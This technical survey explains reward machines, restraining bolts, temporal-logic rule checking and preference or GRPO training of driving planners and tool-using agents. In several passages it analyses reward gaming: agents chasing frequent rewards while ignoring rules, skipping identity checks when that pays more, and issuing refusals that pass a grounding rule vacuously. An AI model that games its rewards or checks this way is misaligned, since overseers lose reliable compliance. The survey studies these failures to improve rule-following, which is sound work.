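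The hardest test used a simulated cheetah-like robot with six joints. When it had to run back and forth between two points, it completed about nine laps per run with counterfactual experience and about six with the hierarchical method. A standard algorithm without either method was still no better than random after 30 million steps. The hierarchical method did best on another task, in which the robot had to pass a series of points and received its main reward only at the last one. Shaping helped in the grid worlds but not in the continuous ones. Counterfactual experience requires extra updates, so learning the four office tasks took about 32 seconds with it and 3 seconds without it.

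### From a formula to a machine

Software can derive the machine from the automaton for an LTL formula, so a developer doesn't have to design it by hand. One way to build that automaton is progression, the rewriting procedure in TRAC. The software starts with the formula, rewrites it for every possible combination of events, and treats each distinct result as a state, counting equivalent formulas as one. It repeats this for the new states until no more appear. For the response duty, this yields the two states described earlier, "nothing owed" and "answer owed".

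A state is accepting if a run that stopped there would satisfy the rule. The usual way to turn the automaton into a reward machine is to give a reward of 1 in accepting states and 0 elsewhere, as Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) describe in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*. In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, though the rules in this section need only a few states.

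The response duty starts in an accepting state, so an agent rewarded at every step could collect rewards for as long as no customer complained. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) allows a formula to include a proposition that is true only when the run ends, so that the agent is rewarded once. Even then, the agent gets the full reward for a run without any complaints.

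### Restraining bolts

De Giacomo and colleagues use the term "restraining bolt" for a set of temporal rules that one party adds to a learning agent designed by another. The name comes from Star Wars, where owners attach a restraining bolt to a droid to limit what it can do. The agent keeps its own task reward. The bolt uses its own sensors to run an automaton for each rule, and gives the agent an additional reward when the rule is satisfied. It also passes the current state of each automaton to the agent, but not the sensor readings.

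One of their examples is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. Without the bolt, the robot learns to bring an item to anyone by the shortest route. It can't recognise people or remember who has had what. The bolt adds the rule that each person gets exactly one drink and one snack, and that minors get no alcohol. The bolt therefore needs each guest's identity and age and a record of what they have received, while the robot needs only the state of the automaton. In a simulation with two guests, the robot learned to follow the rule after about a minute. Another bolt required agents playing the video game Breakout to remove the bricks column by column from left to right. The same bolt worked for an agent that could only move its paddle and for one that could also shoot.

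The agent must be trained with the bolt attached, and the resulting policy needs the automaton states as input whenever it runs. De Giacomo and colleagues do not guarantee that a trained agent will obey. A rule may be impossible for the agent to follow, or the agent may earn more reward by breaking it. For example, if a quick refund without an identity check earns 5 from the task and following the rule earns 1 from the bolt, the best policy is to skip the check. Their paper does not cover how to set the scale of the bolt's rewards.

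Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, show how heavily the rule's reward must be weighted to take priority over the task reward. Above a threshold weight, any policy that maximises the combined reward also maximises the rule's part. The threshold is the range of the task reward divided by ε(1 − γ), where γ is the discount and ε is the gap in rule reward between the best policies and the next best. With task rewards between 0 and 1, a discount of 0.9 and a gap of 0.1, the weight has to exceed 100. The gap is usually unknown, so in practice developers choose the weight by trial and error.

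### When the rule's reward is rare

A large enough weight determines which policy is best, but training may still fail to find that policy. Shah and colleagues show an agent that could earn frequent rewards in small purple areas of a map. The rule required it to keep visiting red, yellow and green areas while avoiding blue, but it earned a reward for this only after a full round. The agent collected the purple rewards and ignored the rule. Their method, CyclER, finds the paths through the automaton that satisfy the rule and rewards progress along whichever path the agent has followed furthest. In three simulated control tasks, it was better than earlier shaping methods at producing policies that both followed the rule and earned a high task reward.

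Adalat and Belardinelli change the truth values instead. Their quantitative reward monitors, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, give each proposition a value between 0 and 1. "Always" takes the lowest value so far, "eventually" the highest, and "and" the lower of its two parts. If successive drafts of an answer deal with 20%, 60% and 50% of a complaint, the value of "eventually answered" goes from 0.2 to 0.6 and stays there. The agent receives this value as its reward at each step, so it learns from partial progress. Once the agent breaks a prohibition, though, the reward stays at zero or at a fixed penalty for the rest of the run.

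These monitors matched or outperformed ones that report only true or false in task completion and speed of learning, depending on the environment. The gain depends on having conditions that can be partly met, such as answering a complaint. Grading helps less with rules about single actions, such as issuing a refund, which an agent either did or did not do.

### Who writes the machine and the labels

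Toro Icarte and colleagues assume that the event detectors never make mistakes, and say it is unclear how to update the machine if a detector is wrong. Writing the detectors is also a lot of work. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, note that most training environments don't report events, so a user has to write a new labelling function for each environment. Their machines instead test the environment's variables directly, for example whether a robot's coordinates lie within a given room. That works when the state consists of numbers, but an email has no such variables.

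*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses a foundation model, a large general-purpose model such as GPT-4o, to generate the reward machine from a task description and a picture of the environment. The model also generates Python code for the labels and a short instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up the blue key". Another model criticises the result over several rounds, and a person can correct it. The policy receives a numerical encoding of the current instruction, so what it learns about blue keys can carry over to red ones.

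On three hard puzzles with keys, doors and obstacles, only the agent trained with these machines succeeded. The other agents that Creus Castanver and colleagues tested, including a language model that played the game directly, made no progress. A similar machine guided an agent through the stages of mining a diamond in a 3D world like Minecraft. Each result is an average over only three training runs. When the researchers asked various open models to write machines for 1,000 tasks, larger models made fewer errors, as judged by another model. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o and would probably write better machines. An error in the machine is still serious, because training will teach the agent the wrong rule. But a person can read a machine with a few states and find the mistake before training starts.

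*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) notes that the label code in ARM-FM has access to the environment's source code. Its own system instead uses a model to label images, and allows for mistakes by tracking the probability of each machine state. Suppose the refund machine is in "unverified", and an identity check occurs on 10% of steps. The model detects 90% of checks but also reports one on 10% of the other steps. When it reports a check, a real one (0.1 × 0.9) and a false alarm (0.9 × 0.1) are equally likely, so the probability of "verified" is 50%. A refund now has an expected reward of 0, whereas a machine that treated the label as certain would give a reward of 1. The paper reports that, in three simulated domains, the system had higher success rates than earlier methods based on image models. The system needs some correctly labelled runs to estimate the error rates.

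### What training cannot guarantee

Even with perfect labels, finite training limits what any algorithm can guarantee. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove that an LTL formula is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable across all environments if and only if it is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps always settles whether it is true. PAC learning requires that, for any margin ε and failure probability δ the user chooses, the algorithm returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of steps the algorithm needs may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

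The argument uses two environments in which the agent has two buttons. In one, the left button leads to the goal with a small probability p, the right button leads to a dead end with the same probability, and otherwise nothing happens. In the other, the buttons are swapped. The best policy always presses the correct button and is certain to reach the goal eventually. But until a press has an effect, the agent can only guess which environment it is in. To meet the PAC standard in both, it needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) steps. For δ = 0.1, that is 16 steps when p is 0.1, 1,609 when p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million when p is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know p, no fixed number of steps is enough.

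The same example works for "never reach the dead end", so the result covers prohibitions as well as duties. The ordering rule, the standing prohibition and the response duty from the shop example are outside the learnable class. The deadline for a single complaint is learnable, because three steps are enough to tell whether it was met.

A known limit on the length of runs removes the obstacle, because every rule is then settled by the last permitted step. Suppose runs in the button example stop after 100 steps and p is 0.0001. Even the best policy reaches the goal in only about 1% of runs, so guessing wrong lowers the success rate by at most one percentage point. With such a limit, events too rare to show up in training have little effect on the result. Language model agents usually have a limit on steps or on the length of their context. However, the number of training steps in the guarantee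 grows with the number of states, and if each state is a whole transcript, there are astronomically many states, so the positive half of the theorem is of little practical use for these agents.

Yang and colleagues leave open whether reward machines are learnable. With a discount, a reward machine becomes an ordinary discounted problem over pairs of environment and machine states. Guarantees exist for such problems, but they concern the discounted reward, not the probability of keeping the rule. At a discount of 0.9, a penalty of 1 for a breach at step 100 counts for less than 0.00003 at the start. A policy can therefore be very close to optimal in discounted reward and still break a standing prohibition late in every run.

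### From control policies to language models

These systems all train control policies, which move a robot or a character in a game. Published examples of a reward machine training a language model's own weights are hard to find, although the calculation would fit easily into current methods. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train language models on tasks that a program can score, the model attempts the same task several times. Training subtracts the group's average from each attempt's score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and reinforces the attempt according to the result. The refund machine could supply the score by reading the finished trace and adding up the rewards. Two proper refunds and two improper ones would give adjusted scores of 1, 1, −1 and −1. But if all four attempts skipped the identity check, every score would equal the average and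 the model would learn nothing. Partial credit helps here. Elkoussy and Perez train a tool-using agent on a compliance score that gives partial credit.

The most closely related methods reward progress through a task. *ProAS* (2026) builds on GRPO by merging successful attempts into a graph, which it uses to measure how far a new attempt has got. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) adds rewards for milestones, because an agent may otherwise make dozens of tool calls before getting any feedback. A graph built from successful attempts records what has worked, which is different from what a rule requires. If most successful refunds skipped the identity check, skipping it would count as progress.

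Other parts of the reward machine approach fit language models less well. An agent that can see its whole transcript can look up whether it verified the customer, so it has less need for the machine state as a memory, at least until software shortens the transcript. Counterfactual experience, which lets a robot reuse a step as if the machine had been in a different state, is harder to apply because the transcript records what happened earlier. A transcript that shows the identity check can't serve as an example of a refund without one.

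## The driving-controller experiment: fine-tuning on formally verified plans

*Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment that trained a language model's own weights on temporal-logic verdicts, using a ranking of plans rather than a reward machine. The researchers asked Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, for driving instructions, such as how to turn right at a traffic light. Software checked each set of instructions against 15 traffic rules written in LTL, and training then made the model more likely to produce the more compliant ones. The share of rules satisfied rose from about 60% to more than 90%. The researchers wanted a software checker to replace the people who usually compare a model's answers in preference training, because human comparison is slow and expensive.

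### From instructions to an automaton

Before training, the model answered the right-turn prompt with five steps: watch the light, move forward if it is green, look left for traffic, check for pedestrians on the right if no car is coming, and turn right if it is safe. In response to a second prompt, the model rewrote these steps in a fixed vocabulary of ten observations, such as "car from left", and four actions (stop, go straight, turn left, turn right). A parser then turned the rewritten steps into a finite automaton whose transitions are labeled with conditions such as "no car from left". This automaton is the driving controller, and the language model plays no part in the driving once it has written the steps.

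A separate state machine models the road. Each state is a combination of observations, and each transition is a change that can happen from one moment to the next. A light that goes from red to green to yellow and back needs only three states, because it never shows two colours at once. If a developer isn't sure which changes are possible, it is safer to allow all of them, but ten observations then produce 1,024 states and about a million transitions. Yang and colleagues instead wrote smaller models for particular places, including a junction with traffic lights, a two-way stop and a roundabout.

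Software then combines the two machines into a product, much as a reward machine's state is paired with the state of its environment. Each state of the product pairs a road state with a position in the plan. The traffic-light model has five states and the automaton for the untrained right-turn plan has six, so the product has at most 30.

### Checking every run at once

TRAC checks one trace, whereas a model checker takes the product and checks whether every possible run follows the rule. There are infinitely many runs, but they are all made up of the same few pairs, so searching the pairs is enough. To test a prohibition, the checker looks for a reachable pair in which the forbidden thing happens. To test an "eventually" rule, it looks for a reachable loop in which the duty stays unfulfilled. If it finds either, it returns the run as a counterexample.

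NuSMV, the model checker in this experiment, found one for the untrained right-turn plan. Rule 5 is

G(car from left ∨ pedestrian at right → ¬turn right).

Under the plan, the vehicle looks left, then checks for pedestrians, then turns. In the counterexample, the light goes back to red and a car arrives from the left just after the vehicle has looked that way. The vehicle doesn't look again and turns into the car's path. Many test drives could go by without a car arriving at that moment. Under the trained model's plan, the vehicle checks for cars and pedestrians together and turns only if both sides are clear. This plan satisfied all 15 rules.

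That pass depends on how the product models time. A real turn takes several seconds, but the product is defined so that the controller observes and acts within a single step, and no car can arrive between the check and the turn. In the NuSMV code published with the paper, the turn comes one step after the check, and nothing in the listing prevents a car from arriving in between.

Yang and colleagues also give a theorem that if the road model includes every change the real system allows, a rule that holds in the product holds in every run of the real system. Their proof treats any recorded run that breaks a rule as a counterexample in the product. This is right for prohibitions but not for "eventually" rules, because a recording can end before a car that must eventually stop has done so. The method also assumes that every action succeeds, so it doesn't cover a car that brakes and skids.

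### What the 15 rules ask for

Nine of the rules either compare an observation and an action at the same step, such as "Never go straight unless the light is green", or just require some action at every step. They all begin with "always", but they are not temporal obligations because a single step is enough to reveal a breach.

The other six use "eventually". Two of them are G(pedestrian → F stop) and G(stop sign → F stop), which are response duties with no limit on the delay. A car that drives past a stop sign and halts at the next junction satisfies the second. A driver has to stop at the sign before entering the junction, which is an ordering rule. The list contains no ordering rules, no deadlines, and no prohibitions that continue after the event that triggered them.

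Counting satisfied rules also produces odd rankings. At a traffic light with no stop sign, a car that never moves breaks only the two rules that require it to move at some point after a green light. It satisfies 13 of the 15 rules (87%), far more than the untrained model's plans did on average. A plan whose only fault is driving straight at a pedestrian satisfies 14, so it ranks above the plan that never moves. The two trained plans printed in the paper make their turns, so training did not simply teach the model to keep the car still.

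### Training on a ranked pair

The count only ranks plans. The model writes several plans for the same task, and in each pair the preferred plan is the one that satisfies more rules. Four plans give up to six pairs. Yang and colleagues collected about 3,000 pairs and trained the model on them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO adjusts the model directly on the pairs, without first training a separate model to predict rewards. During training, it compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, called the reference.

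For a preferred plan A and a rejected plan B, let π(A) be the probability that the model being trained writes A, and π₀(A) the probability under the reference. The margin is

m = [log π(A) − log π₀(A)] − [log π(B) − log π₀(B)],

which measures how far training has shifted the model towards A and away from B. The loss is −log σ(βm), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) and β controls how strongly training holds the model to the reference.

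Suppose A is the right-turn plan that passes every rule and B is the one that fails rule 5. The log-probabilities below are invented, and β is 0.1.

| | log π(A) | log π(B) | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −42 | −40 | 0 | 0.69 |
| After some updates | −38 | −46 | 10 | 0.31 |

The model is at first about seven times as likely to write the faulty plan as the good one, but after the updates it is about 3,000 times as likely to write the good one. The size of each update is proportional to σ(−βm), which drops from 0.5 to 0.27, so pairs the model already ranks correctly have less and less influence.

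The loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall while both plans become less likely, as long as B's probability drops faster. It also does not account for how much the plans differ in compliance, so 15 rules against 14 has the same effect as 15 against 3. Training does not use the counterexample, which shows exactly where a plan goes wrong.

### How far the gain reaches

Training ran for 200 passes over the data, with an evaluation every 20. The number of satisfied rules rose for both training tasks and held-out driving tasks. Yang and colleagues also ran the controllers in Carla, a driving simulator, and checked the recorded runs against the first five rules, each of which held in a larger share of runs after training. They did not test a controller in a real car, but they argue that the results should carry over to real roads because an object detector was about as accurate on street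 photographs as on simulator images.

The held-out tasks were new, but the rules were the same 15 used to rank the training pairs, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would follow a new rule. Some of the gain may also come from clearer wording rather than better driving, and the results don't separate the two. A plan can fail because the model translates its steps badly into the fixed vocabulary, and one stated aim of the training was to produce steps that translate easily.

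People wrote the rules and road models by hand, and the left-turn example shows how much the checker's results depend on them. Before training, the model's plan was to wait for the green arrow, let oncoming traffic clear, and then turn. The checker found that this plan broke a rule about turning without a green arrow. The trained plan stops if the arrow isn't green and turns if it is. It passes all 15 rules, but it is arguably worse to a human reader because it no longer mentions oncoming traffic. The road model for this junction has oncoming cars only while the arrow is not green, so it leaves out drivers who run a red light.

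The plans were also short, with three to five steps in the printed examples. The model wrote each plan in a single answer and never saw the results of its steps. An agent that makes a hundred tool calls has to keep following a rule as new results come in, and this experiment did not test that.

### What later work kept and dropped

*Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (Yang, Ward and colleagues, 2024), from the same research group at the University of Texas at Austin, kept the automaton and the model checker but had GPT-4o mini write short robot programs, which software can convert to automata without a rewriting step. Instead of ranking outputs, the group fine-tuned the model on 100 programs that had passed every rule. The rules were also stricter about time. For example, G(pedestrian → X ¬move) forbids the robot to drive at the next step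 after it sees a pedestrian. Fine-tuning raised the chance of satisfying the rules to nearly 100%, but a single worked example in the prompt did about as well with no training.

They also offer a theorem for longer tasks, which states that a sequence of plans passes a safety rule if every plan passes it and no handover from one plan to the next breaks it. This holds for their own rules, which refer to at most the next step, but fails for a standing prohibition. Suppose one plan closes a customer's account, and the next greets the customer and then issues a refund. Each plan passes the rule "no refunds after the account closes" when checked alone, and so does the handover from closing to greeting, but the whole sequence breaks it. A checker has to carry the state of the prohibition from one plan into the next.

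Yang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LAD-VF*, dropped fine-tuning as well. In their system, a language model revises the prompt whenever the checker reports broken rules. They re-ran the 2023 method for comparison, and it came out best on the original kind of driving task, with 98% of rules satisfied against 86% for the revised prompts. Worked examples in the prompt reached 80%. The order changed when they moved to other robots:

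| Method | Outdoor robot | Indoor robot | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules listed in the prompt | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuning with DPO | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Automatically revised prompt | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Fine-tuning still beat a plain list of the rules on the unfamiliar robots, which fits the 2024 finding that a tuned model improved by about 30% on robots outside its training. But it lost much of its advantage, and a few worked examples did better. Each score comes from only 20 tasks, and the indoor robot had only two rules to follow and the arm only one. The 2023 paper had described some overfitting to driving as expected and defended it as a trade-off of specialising the model.

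Other work tries to reduce how much logic people have to write. *RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) uses the model checker only to label a starting set of plans, then trains a small classifier to help judge new plans against rules in ordinary English. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time in four driving and navigation settings, but it gives an estimated probability instead of a proof. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) keeps the formulas but trains a model to write them, using a reward from a verifier. Such a reward can catch a malformed formula more easily than a well-formed one that expresses the wrong rule, like the stop-sign rule above.

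The training recipe is still in use. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) applies DPO to a model that turns written descriptions into formal planning problems. Planning software supplies all the preference labels in advance. Elkoussy and Perez instead train with GRPO and compute the reward from tool calls the agent has carried out.

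## AgentLTL: training a tool-using agent on a procedure score

AgentLTL, which Elkoussy and Perez published in July 2026, turns a procedure into rules about tool calls, scores a run by how many of the rules it followed, and uses the score as a reward. Unlike the driving experiment, which ranked plans that a model had written in advance, AgentLTL scores the calls an agent made during a run, reading each result as it went. Elkoussy and Perez used it to train a small open model, which then followed procedures better, including some with unfamiliar structures or tool names. They also used the rules to test seven larger models without training them, and to block wrong calls during a run.

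### A rule language with variables

AgentLTL's rules use ready-made tests on the tool calls in a trace:

- Called(t) is true if the agent called tool t at all.
- Before(s, t) is true if the first call to s came before the first call to t.
- InOrder(t₁, …, tₖ) is true if these calls occurred in this order, possibly with others in between.
- CalledWith(t, a) is true if some call to t had the arguments a.

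Rules can also contain variables. "Every number the agent received gets processed" becomes

∀x ∈ numbers: CalledWith(process, x).

The checker collects the numbers from the trace and replaces the rule with one rule per number, so if an earlier tool returned 8, 2 and 46, the rule becomes three rules. The variable can also range over files or customer records. TRAC needs a separate proposition for each file or customer, whereas AgentLTL can fill in the files or customers after the run.

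AgentLTL includes the usual temporal operators, but Elkoussy and Perez define every basic test over the whole trace, whatever step the formula has reached. F Called(refund) therefore means the same as Called(refund). Developers express the order of events with tests such as Before and InOrder. If a developer writes a duty to answer complaints with Called as the only test, an answer that came before the complaint would satisfy it. To state the duty correctly, the developer has to write a custom test that takes the current step into account.

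Before(pay, ship) also differs from ¬ship W paid. It is false if either event never happens, so an agent can't satisfy it by doing nothing, but an agent that correctly withholds the goods from a customer who never pays also fails it. The test compares only the first call of each kind, so one approval before the first deletion covers every later deletion unless the developer adds a rule for each.

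### Six layers and one score

A generator produces each of the benchmark's tasks, works through it with the tools, and derives the rules from the resulting reference trace. The tools do simple arithmetic and have names like tool_a, which give no hint about the procedure. In one task, the first tool returns 8, 2 and 46. The agent has to pass each number to tool_b, which returns 11 every time, and then add up the results with tool_d to get 33.

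The rules fall into six layers with fixed weights:

| Layer | What it checks | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Branch | the agent took the right branch and not the other one | 2 |
| Given arguments | arguments stated in the task are correct | 1.5 |
| Global order | the whole sequence of calls is in order | 4 |
| Pairwise order | one particular call comes before another | 3 |
| Call counts | each tool is called the right number of times | 3 |
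| Exact arguments | all arguments are correct, including calculated ones | 1 |

Exact arguments have a low weight because one early arithmetic error makes many later arguments wrong.

The compliance score is the total weight of the rules that a trace satisfies, divided by the total weight of all its rules. Suppose a refund procedure has a pairwise rule, "check the customer's identity before the refund", with weight 3, and two argument rules with weight 1 each, for the customer number and the amount. An agent refunds the correct amount and then checks the correct customer's identity. It satisfies both argument rules but breaks the pairwise rule, so it scores (1 + 1)/(3 + 1 + 1) = 0.4.

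If the procedure had six more argument rules and the agent satisfied them all, the same premature refund would score 8/11, or 0.73. An agent can therefore get a high average score while breaking the most important rule in every run.

### Seven models without training

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven open models on 360 tasks from 12 templates, such as loops, branches and lists whose items all need processing. The table gives each model's pass rate on global order, then its compliance score and share of correct answers without enforcement and under two kinds of blocking.

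| Model | Global order | No enforcement | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.622 | 0.909 / 98.9% | 0.896 / 84.2% | 0.937 / 91.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.686 | 0.874 / 43.3% | 0.829 / 40.3% | 0.799 / 41.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.450 | 0.831 / 82.8% | 0.891 / 76.7% | 0.724 / 59.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.292 | 0.789 / 50.8% | 0.961 / 91.1% | 0.877 / 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.153 | 0.735 / 94.4% | 0.823 / 71.1% | 0.739 / 64.4% |
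| Gemma-4-26B | 0.111 | 0.617 / 32.5% | 0.717 / 30.0% | 0.623 / 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.119 | 0.596 / 55.6% | 0.867 / 78.6% | 0.530 / 32.5% |

Global order was the weakest layer for all seven. They mostly chose the right tools and called them about the right number of times, but in the wrong order. Elkoussy and Perez attribute many of these failures to shortcuts, such as making several calls at once when each should wait for the one before.

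A model's accuracy was often a poor guide to how well it followed the correct procedure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94.4% of the tasks correctly but passed only 15.3% of the checks on global order. Qwen3-Next-80B had the second-highest compliance score but answered fewer than half the tasks correctly. Some of the order failures may be harmless. The rules come from a single reference trace, so an agent can break one by swapping two calls that don't depend on each other.

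### Why stopping a run often hurt

Under block-and-warn, software refuses a call that breaks a rule and returns a warning, and the agent may try something else. If the agent's next call is an exact repeat, the software treats it as a deliberate override and lets it through. Agents overrode only about 1% of warnings on global order and 4% of warnings on given arguments. Soft-block also refuses the call, but ends the run after a set number of refusals. Neither setting can act on a duty that the agent could still fulfil later.

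Soft-block lowered the share of correct answers for every model. A stopped run never reaches the remaining steps, so it also fails the rules for those steps and usually gives no correct answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's pass rate on branches fell from 65% to 21%, apparently because many runs ended before the agent could take the right branch. Some models had been recovering from their mistakes, and termination prevented this. Elkoussy and Perez add that outside a simulation, stopping halfway through a transaction can do damage.

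Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models. Elkoussy and Perez's table shows accuracy rising for only two, Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, although they write in their limitations section that the method helped most models on both measures. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy fell the most, from 94.4% to 71.1%. This is probably because the model often reached the right answer by making calls in a different order from the reference trace, and the blocker refused calls that would have led to that answer. Elkoussy and Perez have no general account of when blocking helps. Unlike these warnings, the shield in MENTOR also advises the agent on its next step.

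### A rule about files, compared with a judge

A separate experiment used the variables to write a rule about evidence. Every file, function or other code name in the agent's final answer must appear in a file it read during the run. Elkoussy and Perez call an answer "grounded" if it passes. They asked three models 160 questions about where a function or class is defined in 16 Python projects. In one run, the agent listed three directories of the plotting library matplotlib, opened no file, and named a plausible but wrong location.

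At most 4.1% of any model's answers were both correct and grounded under either of two prompts. The two larger models answered correctly about half the time, but their answers were almost never grounded. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that models answer from memory, and write in the main text that accuracy fell from 52% to 24% as projects became less popular. Their detailed table shows the reverse, with 52% on the least popular projects and 24% on the most popular, which counts against memory as the explanation. The rule is also very strict, since an agent that finds the right file still fails if it mentions one other file that it didn't open.

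A stricter prompt instructed the agents to state only what they had read and otherwise say they didn't know. More answers passed, but for Qwen3.5-397B, 91.7% of the passing answers were refusals, which satisfy the rule vacuously because they name no files.

They also gave the traces to a language model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and asked whether each answer was supported. The judge agreed with the rule on 77.6% of 1,917 traces, only slightly more than the roughly 75% expected by chance, given that the judge accepted 6.4% of answers and the rule 20.9%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09. The two can disagree when an agent opens the wrong file and then names it as the answer. The rule accepts this because the agent read the file, while a judge that knows the library can tell that the answer is wrong. The rule takes almost no compute and always gives the same result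 for the same trace, but it checks only whether the agent read the evidence, not whether the evidence supports the claim.

### How group relative policy optimisation uses the score

For training, Elkoussy and Perez used GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. Because it scores each run against other runs at the same task, it doesn't need the second model that many older methods train to estimate how much reward to expect. The adjusted score is called the advantage. For a run with reward r, it is

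A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose four runs earn rewards of 1.0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The mean is 0.5. The squared differences from it are 0.25, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.09, so the standard deviation is 0.3. (This divides by the number of runs, as does the formula in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026).)

| Run | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
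|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.00 |

Training then makes the text the model wrote in run 1 more likely and the text it wrote in the other runs less likely, with the strongest push away from run 4. A cap limits how much one update can change the probability of any word, and a penalty discourages large departures from the original model.

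Because advantages are relative, training can reinforce a run that broke a rule. Without run 1, the remaining rewards of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 give advantages of 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. If the runs that scored 0.4 issued the refund before the identity check, training makes that behaviour more likely. Scoring only perfect runs above zero would avoid this, but all three runs would then score zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

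Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. Three runs at 0.80 and one at 0.79 get the same advantages as three at 1 and one at 0. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) discusses this bias, but points out that removing the division gives less weight to tasks on which the model rarely succeeds.

AgentLTL's checker records which rule each run broke, but standard GRPO gives every word in a run the same advantage. Training therefore makes a proper identity check in an otherwise bad run less likely, along with the mistakes. Scoring each step separately doesn't easily fix this. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) describes how the penalty for a failed run can outweigh a small reward for read-only steps, such as looking up a reservation, so training suppresses lookups the agent needs.

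### The training run

Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with about four billion parameters, using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. They used 300 tasks from 15 simplified templates with four tools and at most eight calls. Some tasks had an unrelated call added at the beginning, the end or both, to discourage the model from memorising fixed sequences. Each task was run 16 times, and the 4,800 runs took 317 hours on one small Nvidia machine.

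The reward had three parts:

R = 0.5 × compliance + 0.25 × answer + 0.25 × closeness.

The answer part of the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong number in the right format and 0 otherwise. Closeness is e^−d, where d is the total distance between the agent's calls and the reference trace. Each missing call, extra call or wrong tool adds 1 to d, and each call to the right tool with wrong arguments adds 0.5. If the reference trace is tool_a(1), tool_b(2) and the agent calls tool_a(9), tool_c(0), tool_b(2), then d is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and closeness is 0.22. If the compliance score is 0.4 and the answer is wrong but in the right format, the total reward is about 0.28, with 0.2 from compliance, 0.025 from the answer and 0.056 from closeness.

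All three parts rose together on a validation set. Compliance went from 0.511 to 0.770, the answer score from 0.296 to 0.728 and closeness from 0.301 to 0.782.

Elkoussy and Perez then compared the model before and after training on several sets of tasks:

| Test set | Tasks | Compliance | Correct answers | Calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patterns | 83 | 0.564 → 0.850 | 4.8% → 67.5% | 5.1 → 5.0 |
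| Familiar patterns with extra calls | 100 | 0.619 → 0.769 | 12.0% → 46.0% | 6.2 → 5.6 |
| Unseen patterns | 39 | 0.628 → 0.803 | 7.7% → 46.2% | 6.3 → 5.8 |
| New tool names | 39 | 0.647 → 0.772 | 23.1% → 61.5% | 5.2 → 5.7 |
| Full benchmark | 360 | 0.562 → 0.775 | 13.4% → 57.2% | 50.5 → 9.1 |

The full benchmark is the one used to test the seven larger models. After training, the small model came close to Gemma-4-31B without enforcement, though Gemma is about eight times its size. Part of the small model's gain came from no longer getting stuck in loops. Before training, it made about 50 calls per run on the full benchmark and repeatedly broke the order rules without making progress.

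### Did the model learn procedure?

Elkoussy and Perez conclude that the results are consistent with the model learning procedural structure instead of memorising tool names and sequences. The test with renamed tools is good evidence that the model didn't just memorise names. For example, tool_a might become verify_checksum and tool_d aggregate_metrics, with different argument names as well, and the gain was as large as on the unseen patterns. The number of calls barely changed on the smaller test sets, so the model wasn't just trying more often.

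Only two patterns were unseen, a loop that stops at a target and a series of branches, and both resemble the training templates, which also contain loops and branches. The rise from 3 to 18 correct answers out of 39 is too large to be chance, though with so few tasks the final rate could be off by about 16 percentage points either way. The strongest test of transfer was a benchmark template that explores a graph with tools absent from training. Accuracy there rose from 13.3% to 46.7%, but this is one template with 30 tasks.

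After training, the agent did worse on some tasks and still failed others completely. On the full benchmark, accuracy stayed at 0% for a template that combines nested loops with branching. On a simpler nested-loop template used in training, accuracy fell from six correct answers out of seven (85.7%) to one (14.3%). Elkoussy and Perez explain the high starting figure as a nearly vacuous pass, in which the untrained model skipped the inner loop. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the untrained model's compliance score of 0.956 on those tasks, because a run that skipped the inner calls should have failed the rules on call counts and order.

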